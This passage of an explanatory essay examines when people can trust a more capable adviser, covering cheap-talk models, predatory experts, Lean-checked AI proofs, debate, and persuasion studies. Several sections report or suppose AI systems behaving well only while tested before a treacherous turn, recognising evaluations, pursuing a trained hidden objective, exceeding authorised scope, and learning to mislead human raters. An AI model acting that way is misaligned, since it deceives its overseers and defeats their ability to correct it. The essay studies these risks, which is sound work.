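Making the engineer cleverer would not reduce any of these errors, because he already knows exactly the right amount. *Advice and Competence* (Hafer, Landa and a co-author, 2025) goes further and describes circumstances in which an adviser's competence is in tension with the quality of advice a political leader can expect.

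The last column may be surprising. Unless the engineer's bias is more than about £289,000, the council would do better to let him spend the money than to listen to him and decide for itself. It can work this out only because it knows how biased he is. The person in the gene case doesn't know what the system wants, and if its goals are very different from theirs, letting it decide could be the worst option. (Total trust avoids this problem by assuming that the expert's honest probabilities go with the listener's own payoffs.)

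The model also has outcomes in which the council ignores the engineer, and he talks nonsense because nobody is listening. This can happen even between people who want exactly the same thing. Sobel and Crawford concentrate on the most informative outcome, which both sides would prefer before the engineer learns the right amount. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in Sobel and Crawford's proof that outcomes with separate ranges exist, but confirmed that the theorem is correct.

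A biased adviser can sometimes be more informative if people ask a different question. Wolitzky gives an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two products and wants the customer to buy either one. Nobody would believe him if he said both were excellent, but he has no reason to lie about which is better. If each product's value to the customer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, learning that one is better raises its expected value from 1/2 to 2/3. In the example, the chance of a sale also rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so both the seller and the customer gain. This works only if he doesn't care which product she buys.

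Proof helps more. A pianist can prove by playing that she plays at least this well, but not that she plays no better, since she might be holding back. According to *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007), the engineer's bias would stop mattering if he could similarly prove that the wall needs at least a certain amount of spending. He wants more spending, so he would prove the highest figure he could, and the council would assume that anything higher was too much. This works only if the council can follow the proof.

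### An expert who abuses trust

A council that knows its engineer's bias can allow for it, but people often don't know that an expert means them harm. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (Lackey, 2021) discusses such cases, including that of an American gynaecologist who used his position to sexually assault thousands of patients over 30 years.

In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel describes Lackey's argument against preemption, the view that an authority's judgment should replace our own reasons. A patient objects to something her doctor does, and he assures her that it is standard practice. That is a medical question, and he is an authority on medicine. If his judgment replaces her own reasons on medical questions, she has to believe him, and therefore has to believe that he isn't assaulting her.

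Hexsel defends a limited version of preemption. He points out that it tells a layperson to adopt what an authority *believes*, and this doctor doesn't believe what he says. He admits that this may seem like a technicality, since a patient can have good reason to think a lying doctor believes what he says. But if the doctor was acting suspiciously before he reassured her, she no longer has good reason to take him at his word.

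It is harder to see what she can do if he reassures her first and the assault comes afterwards. Hexsel thinks she can reason like this:

1. Either he is assaulting me or he isn't.
2. If he isn't, he will tell me that this is standard practice.
3. If he is, he will tell me the same thing.
4. So his telling me this is, by itself, no reason to believe that he isn't assaulting me.

None of this requires medical knowledge, so preemption doesn't stop her from using it. By Bayes' rule, his saying it shouldn't change the odds, because he is about equally likely to say it either way. Once she sees this, she can go back to her own reasons for thinking something is wrong.

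Hexsel's reply seems to show that preemption doesn't require the patient to believe a liar. But a patient could reason the same way about an honest doctor, who would also say that a procedure was standard. This reasoning gives her grounds to ignore the assurance, but not a way to tell whether this doctor is dangerous. To judge that, she needs other evidence, such as what he is doing, what another doctor or a nurse says about it, or whether he objects to having someone else in the room. A patient who has never had the examination may have very little of this evidence, whether she follows preemption or weighs everything she knows.

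### Good behaviour under test

Bostrom doubts that testing a very capable AI system before relying on it would be enough to settle worries about its motives. If its goals conflicted with those of its developers, it might realise that it would achieve more by behaving well until people trusted it or could no longer stop it. He calls the later change in its behaviour a *treacherous turn*. This is hard to guard against because we should expect good behaviour during testing both from a system with good goals and from one that is waiting to turn.

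Suppose we initially think there is a 10% chance that a system has bad goals, and suppose a system with good goals would pass every test. If a system with bad goals has a 1% chance of failing each test, then after 1,000 passes the chance that this system has bad goals falls to about 1 in 200,000. But if a system with bad goals would always recognise the tests and behave well, the chance stays at 10% however many tests it passes.

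Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has bad goals, and that one in ten systems with bad goals can recognise tests and behave well during them. Passing 1,000 tests would lower the chance that the system has bad goals to about 1.1%, and more tests of the same kind would hardly lower it further. If half of the systems with bad goals could recognise tests and behave well during them, the chance would stay above 5%. A more capable system is presumably better at recognising tests, so the same perfect record is weaker evidence of its good intentions. On factual questions, by contrast, greater capability gives us more reason to rely on a system.

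There is some evidence that AI systems recognise tests. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that training had greatly reduced how often OpenAI's models acted covertly, for example by withholding information from the people they worked for. But the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so the real improvement may have been smaller than it looked.

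Tests can still find problems. In September 2026 Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the report, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a case of a highly capable system behaving badly, but it doesn't support the strongest version of Bostrom's worry, since the system didn't hide the behaviour well enough to pass.

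### Danaher's comparison with skeptical theism

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher compared Bostrom's argument to a move in the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if it were necessary for some greater good. They then describe suffering that doesn't seem necessary for anything, such as a deer burning unseen in a forest fire. Because it doesn't seem necessary, they conclude that it probably isn't, and so there is probably no such God.

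*Skeptical theists* believe in God and reject the step from "this evil doesn't seem necessary" to "this evil probably isn't necessary". They argue that people know only some of the goods and evils there are, and have no good reason to think that these are typical of the rest. God might therefore have a reason for allowing the evil, even if people couldn't understand it.

Danaher thinks Bostrom uses the same argument, that we can't judge a vastly superior mind by what we see it do, in the opposite direction. Critics propose testing an AI system repeatedly and releasing it if it seems benevolent. Bostrom replies that seeming benevolent doesn't show that it is, because a superintelligence could be following a plan too long or complicated for people to recognise.

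Critics of skeptical theism object that it has terrible consequences. Imagine walking through a wood and finding a child tied to a tree, bleeding and close to death. Obviously you should help. But a skeptical theist who thinks that any suffering might serve some unknown greater good seems to have no way of knowing whether helping would prevent that good. The philosopher Scott Sehon calls the result *moral paralysis*. He argues that such a person should have no confidence in any of her moral judgments. Defenders of skeptical theism deny that this follows, and Danaher doesn't take sides. (Whether an unknown reason could justify a terrible act comes up again in a later section.)

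He thinks the treacherous turn might cause a similar paralysis, though only in our dealings with AI. If a system could also hide how capable it is, we would have reason to suspect every system, even those that seem too simple to be dangerous. In 2015, for example, he wrote that for all anyone knew, Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson, a program that had won a quiz show, might already be superintelligent and biding their time.

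Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this. One is a *reductio*, an argument that an idea must be wrong because it leads to something absurd. Suspecting a quiz program of plotting is absurd, and engineers have long relied successfully on testing. Danaher also compares Bostrom's doubt to Hume's argument that we can't infer that the sun will rise tomorrow because it always has. Hume may have been right about the logic, but everyone sensibly ignores this in daily life. Perhaps engineers should ignore the treacherous turn too, and keep testing carefully.

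The other conclusion is that we should worry even more than Bostrom does. People can imagine only a small part of what a superintelligence could do, so they shouldn't dismiss a scenario because it seems outlandish. In that case, Danaher says, we should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has already made the turn. Pointing to the benefits of AI wouldn't help, because a system that benefits people now might still do more harm than good in the end.

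Danaher doesn't choose between the two conclusions, but he gives one reason to favour the more cautious one. According to theists, God made everything, so everything we experience is some evidence of what God intends. An AI system didn't make the world, and its developers may have seen the system only in artificial tests, so they have much less evidence about its intentions.

### Which conclusion is stronger

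The reductio depends on a comparison with Hume that seems mistaken. Whether the sun rises doesn't depend on whether we are watching. Hume's doubt applies equally to every prediction, so it gives us no reason to distrust one thing more than another. Doubt about a strategic adviser is the ordinary kind people already have about each other. A shop owner knows that a new cashier who plans to steal will probably be honest while the manager stands next to him. She counts the till after he has been alone with it, but she doesn't conclude that she can know nothing about cashiers.

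A treacherous turn requires a system that has long-term goals, understands its situation and can plan around it. Nobody had good evidence that the quiz program Watson met any of these conditions, and its designers knew a good deal about how it worked, so taking the possibility of a treacherous turn seriously doesn't require suspecting Watson. Suspicion is more reasonable for a system that has shown it can recognise tests, as some now have.

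The two cases also differ in a way that supports caution. Skeptical theists usually have other reasons to believe God is good, and they appeal to human ignorance only to protect that belief from counterevidence. In a footnote, Danaher mentions Richard Swinburne's argument that a being who knew everything might have to be perfectly good. A finite AI system doesn't know everything, and if Dung is right, its intelligence doesn't guarantee that it is good. If its record of good behaviour isn't strong evidence either, we may have very little reason to think it means well.

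Danaher's more cautious conclusion goes too far if it means ending all AI research. We can't work out how likely a system is to be deceiving us just from knowing that it could be, and deception is much less likely for some systems than for others. If nothing we observed could be evidence about a system's goals, we would also have no evidence that they were bad. We would be left with our initial assumptions, which vary widely from person to person.

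A test seems to be evidence of good intent only to the extent that an adviser with bad intent would probably fail it. Correct answers about chemistry are therefore almost no evidence. How an adviser behaves when it could gain from misleading people and doesn't expect to be caught is much better evidence, but this is harder to test in a system that is good at working out what people are doing.

The charge of moral paralysis is also less serious for advice than for religion. The person who finds the child in the wood has to choose between helping and walking away, and either might be a terrible mistake. Someone who doubts the advice about the gene can leave it alone for now, and nobody will be worse off than before they asked. Waiting would do much more harm if the system had offered a cure for a disease that was killing people every day.

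## Checking an answer that the checker could not have produced

Someone who can check an answer herself doesn't need to know what the adviser wants. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is not prime, because it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Finding those two factors reportedly took him three years of Sundays. Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm them in a few minutes without having to trust Cole.

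If most advice from a superior adviser were like this, its motives would matter much less. Researchers disagree about how much of it would be.

### When checking is easier

Computer scientists use the name *NP* for problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. One example is whether a given number has a factor between 2 and 200 million, where the factor itself is the proof. Most computer scientists believe that no computer could solve every NP problem quickly, which would make some answers much harder to find than to check. Similarly, each line of a formal mathematical proof must follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a patient clerk can check a proof that mathematicians needed centuries to find.

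Some chess advice is easy to check, but much of it isn't. Suppose a grandmaster recommends a move to a novice. If the move forces checkmate on the next turn, the novice can go through the opponent's replies, rarely more than a few dozen, and see that none prevents it. But if the move only puts a knight on a better square, and this pays off thirty moves later, the novice has no way to confirm it. With 30 options at each turn, there are about 590 trillion ways to play just the next ten turns.

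John Wentworth, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. He thinks problems like factoring mislead people because they belong to NP, which contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program stops.

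We could get around this by asking the programmer to include a proof that the program stops. Checking would then be easy again, but we would have to reject any program that came without one. So whether checking is easier depends partly on which answers we are willing to accept.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks that evaluating work, including research, is usually much easier than producing it. Something like this must be true of science, or students couldn't learn to recognise good experiments they would never have thought of. John Wentworth believes that people miss far more flaws than they realise. His example is the portable air conditioner with a single hose, which blows hot air out of the window and so draws warm air into the house from outside. Customers feel the cold air from the front and give the machine excellent reviews. Christiano replied that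 the design does lose efficiency, but less than Wentworth had claimed.

The customer didn't know where to look, but once somebody has pointed out the problem with the hose, she can test for it with a thermometer in the next room. Christiano's view is therefore most plausible when someone else can find the flaws and show them to the checker. Wentworth's is most plausible when nobody who would tell the checker about a flaw can find it, which becomes more likely as the adviser's lead over everyone else grows.

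### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. They describe purported progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

Outsiders could learn little about the model, because they couldn't question it and OpenAI didn't publish the prompts. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The manuscripts alone therefore give readers a poor idea of what the model's failures look like. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. In the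 meantime, mathematicians have had to judge the answers themselves.

For some of the results they had help from Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in steps so small that a computer can check each one. The part of Lean that does the checking, its *kernel*, is a short program that applies fixed rules of logic. The aim of such formal proofs, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it, is to "remove expertise and persuasion from the picture". About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, a figure that Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) was still giving in late November. (Quanta Magazine puts the share at the time of release at about a third.)

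People have to check the other results by reading them. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but we can't treat this as an error rate, because experts haven't worked through all the others. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable. He also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about those without a Lean proof.

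OpenAI has offered a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations. The number theorist Dongryul Kim says the proof has simplified his own work by removing some technical difficulties. But in late November nobody had yet verified it, and Kim doubted that anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article. Kim can't vouch for the proof, and if it is wrong, anything he builds on it may be wrong too.

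### How outsiders checked 17 million lines

The most thorough outside check so far was of a proof from another company. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with help from Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code but no ordinary paper. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

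A day later the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof. Their checks answered four questions that Kevin Buzzard, an expert on Lean, had posted the week before. He had asked whether the theorem as written in Lean means what mathematicians had in mind, whether the code runs without errors, whether it proves that theorem, and whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel.

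Computers did most of this work. Sutherland confirmed that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. To guard against a bug in Lean's kernel, the checkers also ran the proof through kernels written by other people in other programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that two of the checking programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

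The question about the statement needs human judgment, but on a much smaller scale. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, and the checkers used two comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that. A mathematician who wants to know what the code proves only has to read this definition and the ones it relies on. Because the definition existed before the proof, neither Alpöge nor Claude could have swapped in an easier claim.

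A week and a half earlier, a formal proof had also settled an older case. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. His proof had some problems, and the corrected argument, which is more than 500 pages long, was not formally verified until November 2026.

Checking is much harder when a company shows its proof to only a few people. In late October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on a sound mathematical foundation. But it has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examines it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. For now, everyone else can judge the claim only by how reliable its source is.

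### What a Lean proof leaves unchecked

A proof assistant such as Lean can establish that a formal statement follows from the axioms and assumptions used, as *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) explains. It can't establish that the statement means what its readers think. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so Lean defines 2 − 5 as 0 when subtracting them. Someone could therefore prove in Lean that *a* − *b* is never negative. The proof would be valid, but a reader who took it to be about ordinary subtraction would believe something false.

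In the same way, no amount of checking the gene against the question as worded would reveal that the person wanted something else.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that the paper published with it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a claim from school algebra, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, but they wrote a bad proof that factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0 instead of 1. They asked a version of ChatGPT to turn their proof into Lean code. It returned a valid Lean proof, but that proof used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so it didn't confirm the original argument.

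They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's best-known mathematical result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. It published a paper and a Lean proof. At one point the paper bounds the size of a function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, which makes it weaker, and it relies on a different infinite series. Bastounis and his co-authors say that the Lean proof doesn't verify the paper's argument, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

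Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary language is harder, in a precise sense, than telling whether a program will stop. Mathematicians can still check a particular statement carefully, as they did for the Riemann Hypothesis.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who are experts on formal proof, report in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that many of the manuscripts in the October release differ from their Lean versions in subtle or significant ways. They also found most of the written explanations impenetrable.

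This matters for advice in general, because people want reasons as well as verdicts. A mathematician who reads the Navier–Stokes paper to learn *why* the solutions become infinite is relying on an explanation that nobody has machine-checked. A Lean proof also does not show that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) observes. In late November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

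### When people's judgments are the test

Most questions have no equivalent of Lean, so people have to judge the answers themselves. Developers also use such judgments to train AI systems by rewarding the answers that people rate highly, so they can only reward what looks right to those people.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its owners watch the diamond through a camera. A thief steals it and puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The system's internal model of the vault includes the theft, but the owners see nothing wrong. They would like to ask, "Is the diamond still there?" and get an answer based on what the system knows. The problem of training a system to give such answers is called *eliciting latent knowledge*.

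Training could produce a system that reports what it knows, or one that reports what it predicts a person watching the camera would believe. Suppose the owners train the system on 10,000 questions and mark its answers themselves. If they mark every answer correctly, both kinds of system get full marks, and the training gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. If a screen fools them on 100 of the questions, the system that reports what it knows scores 99%, while the one that predicts their beliefs still scores 100%. Training then favours the wrong system because of the cases in which the owners most need its help.

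The three researchers considered a series of possible fixes and found a way each could fail. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so their failure to find one doesn't show that ordinary training usually goes wrong.

Some evidence suggests that we can get at a system's knowledge without relying on its answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then trained a *probe*, a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. They measured accuracy by how well a score separated the two. Their best probe recovered 89% of the accuracy that the models lost when Bob was mentioned, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. This is encouraging, but the researchers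 could check the harder answers too. If an adviser knew far more than we do, we couldn't tell how much of its knowledge a probe had missed.

### Evaluating the process behind an answer

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), distinguishes between evaluating an AI system's output and evaluating the process that produced it. A person evaluates the output by reading a proof or repeating an experiment. She evaluates the process by asking how developers trained the system, how it behaves elsewhere, and what happens inside it. These are close to a content check and a source check, though a source's track record covers only part of what Carlsmith means by process.

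People normally judge research both by evaluating the output and by understanding the process that produced it. A journal editor who can't follow a paper may still trust it because she knows how the laboratory works. Carlsmith thinks the balance depends on the kind of research. If the goal is to raise a score on a well-designed test, the output is easy to evaluate. Conceptual work, such as an argument that some training method is safe, has no such score, and experts often disagree about it for years, so judging it depends much more on understanding the process.

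Anthropic tested one form of process evaluation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to do whatever the system that scored its answers was biased towards, including putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. The fourth could talk to the model but couldn't examine its internal workings or its training data. All the teams had an advantage over people seeking advice, because they knew there was something to find. A system that recognises an audit could also behave differently during it, as the previous section explained.

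### Debate in front of a weaker judge

The customer who bought the air conditioner would have done better with a critic's help. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei made this idea a method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and the developers train both systems to win. The method relies on the hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose.

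A novice chess player can't tell whether a grandmaster is right that White is winning, since a full check would involve trillions of lines of play. But he can ask two grandmasters to play the position out. If White has a forced win, the grandmaster playing White can win whatever Black tries, and if not, Black can pick a reply that refutes the claim. The novice sees only one line of play and only has to recognise whether it ends in checkmate.

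Irving and his co-authors prove a result of this kind. A judge who can make only quick checks can settle any question in NP if a single adviser supplies the short proof. The same judge can settle any question in PSPACE by listening to two debaters who play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory but perhaps an astronomical amount of time, such as who wins from a given position in many board games with a limited number of moves. Nearly all computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

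The proof requires debaters who never miss the best move and a judge who is never wrong about the last step. Human judges do make mistakes, and a debater can look for them. Beth Barnes and Christiano found a more basic problem when they studied debates between people, which they called *obfuscated arguments* (2020).

Suppose a dishonest debater offers an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater is fairly sure that the conclusion is wrong, but he has to show the judge where the argument fails. If he picks a step at random, he has one chance in a hundred of finding the false one. If he picks any other step, the judge finds nothing wrong with it, and the dishonest debater wins. Letting the honest debater say that there must be an error somewhere wouldn't help, because a dishonest debater could then say the same about any long, sound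 argument.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offer a partial solution. One debater, the *prover*, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the *estimator*, says how probable each one is. The prover can then dispute one of the estimates, and the debate moves to that smaller claim.

The estimator no longer has to find the false step. He can give each of the 100 steps a 99% probability of being correct. If we treat the steps as independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound (0.99¹⁰⁰). The prover can't gain by objecting to any one estimate, because she doesn't know which step is false either.

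But this guarantee covers only claims that have a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in the estimates. The argument in this example isn't stable, because if the estimator had given each step 99.9%, the whole argument would have been rated at about 90%. An honest prover with a long argument like this would have to find a stable one for the same conclusion, and we don't know how many important truths have one.

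### Experiments with weaker judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Salman Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people who already had strong opinions. Participants judged factual claims about Covid-19 and climate change. Some talked to two AI advisers that argued for opposite sides, and others to a single adviser. Debate made their judgments 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a single adviser did. On Covid-19, people with mainstream beliefs gained up to 15.2 points, while sceptics gained 4.7. Debate seems to help least when the judge starts with a mistaken belief.

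In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in four games, and used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed as the gap between judge and adviser widened. They measured the gap in Elo points, the system used to rank chess players, in which a player 400 points ahead should score about 91% against the weaker one. At that gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in a game of deception, 10.0% in a game about finding a flaw hidden in computer code, and 9.4% in a game of strategy. A superintelligence could be much more than 400 points ahead of its judge.

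Earlier experiments mostly used questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer such questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate at greater length. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% after hearing a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters. Human judges' accuracy rose from 60% without help to 88% with debate, and weaker AI judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

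These are large gains, but they depend on the setting. The debaters knew more than the judges only because they had read the story, and they could prove a point with quotations that the judges could verify. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also tested debate on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judges saw everything the debaters did but reasoned less well. Debate still beat a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer, but results were mixed when it was compared with letting the judges answer on their own. The second comparison is more worrying for an adviser whose main advantage is better reasoning.

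### Why feeling convinced is not enough

Someone who can't check an argument, such as the person in the gene case, might judge it by whether it convinces her. By Bayes' rule, her conviction is evidence for a claim only if she is less likely to be convinced of false claims than true ones. If an adviser can convince her of 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones, being convinced multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 9/8, which raises a probability of 50% to about 53%.

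AI systems are already very good at convincing people. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This is a problem because the most persuasive systems don't seem to be the most accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by many of the same researchers, about 77,000 people in Britain talked to one of 19 AI models about political issues. Training the models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the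 methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

People can be misled in this way even if nobody intends it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on human approval in the ordinary way and gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether its answers were right. After training, the model was no better at the tasks, but people approved of its answers more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about a long text. It rose by 18.3 points on programming tasks, partly because the model had learned to write code that was harder to check.

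The time limit probably made this worse, and people with a whole day might have caught many of the errors. But even a patient checker eventually falls behind if the adviser's work keeps getting longer. Nobody has time to check 17 million lines, so mathematicians left those to a kernel, which persuasive wording can't influence.

### How far a content check can reach

A formal proof allows a content check of almost everything except the meaning of its statement. Other kinds of advice allow less.

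We can check a short-term prediction by waiting. If an adviser forecasts a company's profit for the next quarter, we can score the forecast three months later without understanding it. But a forecast that people read can also change the outcome. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives an example in which a company's actual profit is 70% of what it would have been without a prediction, plus 60% of whatever the adviser predicts. Suppose the profit would have been 6 without a prediction. If the adviser predicts 6, the company makes 7.8. If it predicts 10.5, the company makes 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5), so the adviser gets a perfect score even though its own prediction raised the profit from 6 to 10.5.

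Their solution is to hide a random selection of the forecasts and score the adviser only on those. Since nobody reads the hidden forecasts, they can't affect the outcome. The adviser then does best by predicting what would happen if it said nothing, and it gives the same answer when people do read it. This works only if the outcome becomes known without the advice. For a forecast about whether a medical treatment works, someone would have to try the treatment in the hidden cases too.

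Advice about which project to pursue is harder to score, because people see only the results of the project they chose. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the research project the adviser picks and another chosen at random, then comparing the two. A single comparison would prove little, but a few dozen might show whether the adviser chooses better than chance.

The result of a long-term plan may come too late to be of use. People can check the early steps, or look for signs that the plan is working, but these can mislead them. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were known to predict sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of them with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo. The doctors had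 checked the effect they could measure quickly, and it misled them about whether patients would live longer. The trial revealed the mistake within a few years because it could compare many patients, which would be impossible with a plan for the whole of humanity.

Later results may never settle a value judgment. In the gene case, experts could confirm that future deaths would fall as far as possible, but they couldn't test whether this would be worth the end of humanity. The person could still check the system's argument for factual errors, or ask whether its principles would also recommend something she is sure is wrong. But the second check relies on her own moral judgment, and the system might say that her judgment needs correcting.

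## Whether anyone can be identified as an expert on morality

If a system that knows far more than a person gives her moral advice, she has to decide whether it also understands morality better than she does. In Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates wonders how anyone could tell a real doctor from a pretender. It seems that only another doctor could ask him about medicine and know whether his answers were right.

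### How laypeople recognise an expert

Yet people with no medical training often do find good doctors. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when two experts disagree:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what qualified judges think of them, including the degrees and licences they hold;
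- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

Most of this evidence is less useful if the adviser has no human peers. A layperson usually can't check the premises of an expert's argument, but Goldman thinks she can learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other can't, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that coaching can also produce quick, smooth replies. A far superior adviser could also be convincing even when it was wrong.

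Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, so that its answer multiplies the odds in favor of that answer by 9. If a second, equally good adviser independently reaches the same answer, the two together multiply the odds by 81. If the second adviser always repeats the first, the figure stays at 9. Goldman shows that it also stays at 9 if the follower agrees with only 80% of the first adviser's answers, provided the rate is the same for right and wrong ones. If the follower agrees with 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, the figure rises only to about 10.7. AI systems that learned from much the same text may be closer to followers than to independent experts.

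Credentials depend on examiners who know the subject, and nobody could examine an adviser that knew far more than everyone else. Goldman adds that people trained by proven experts probably share their skill. But the developers of an AI system don't have to be experts in the subjects it advises on.

Evidence about interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. People can similarly find out who profits from an AI system's advice, but finding out what the system itself is aiming at is much harder.

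Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, and we can use them even if the adviser has no peers. His example is the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people can't tell today whether this is true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, we can conclude that she knows something we don't, even if we never learn how she makes them. To judge a moral adviser in the same way, we would need moral claims that are hard to assess now but easy to assess later.

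### Why moral claims are hard to check

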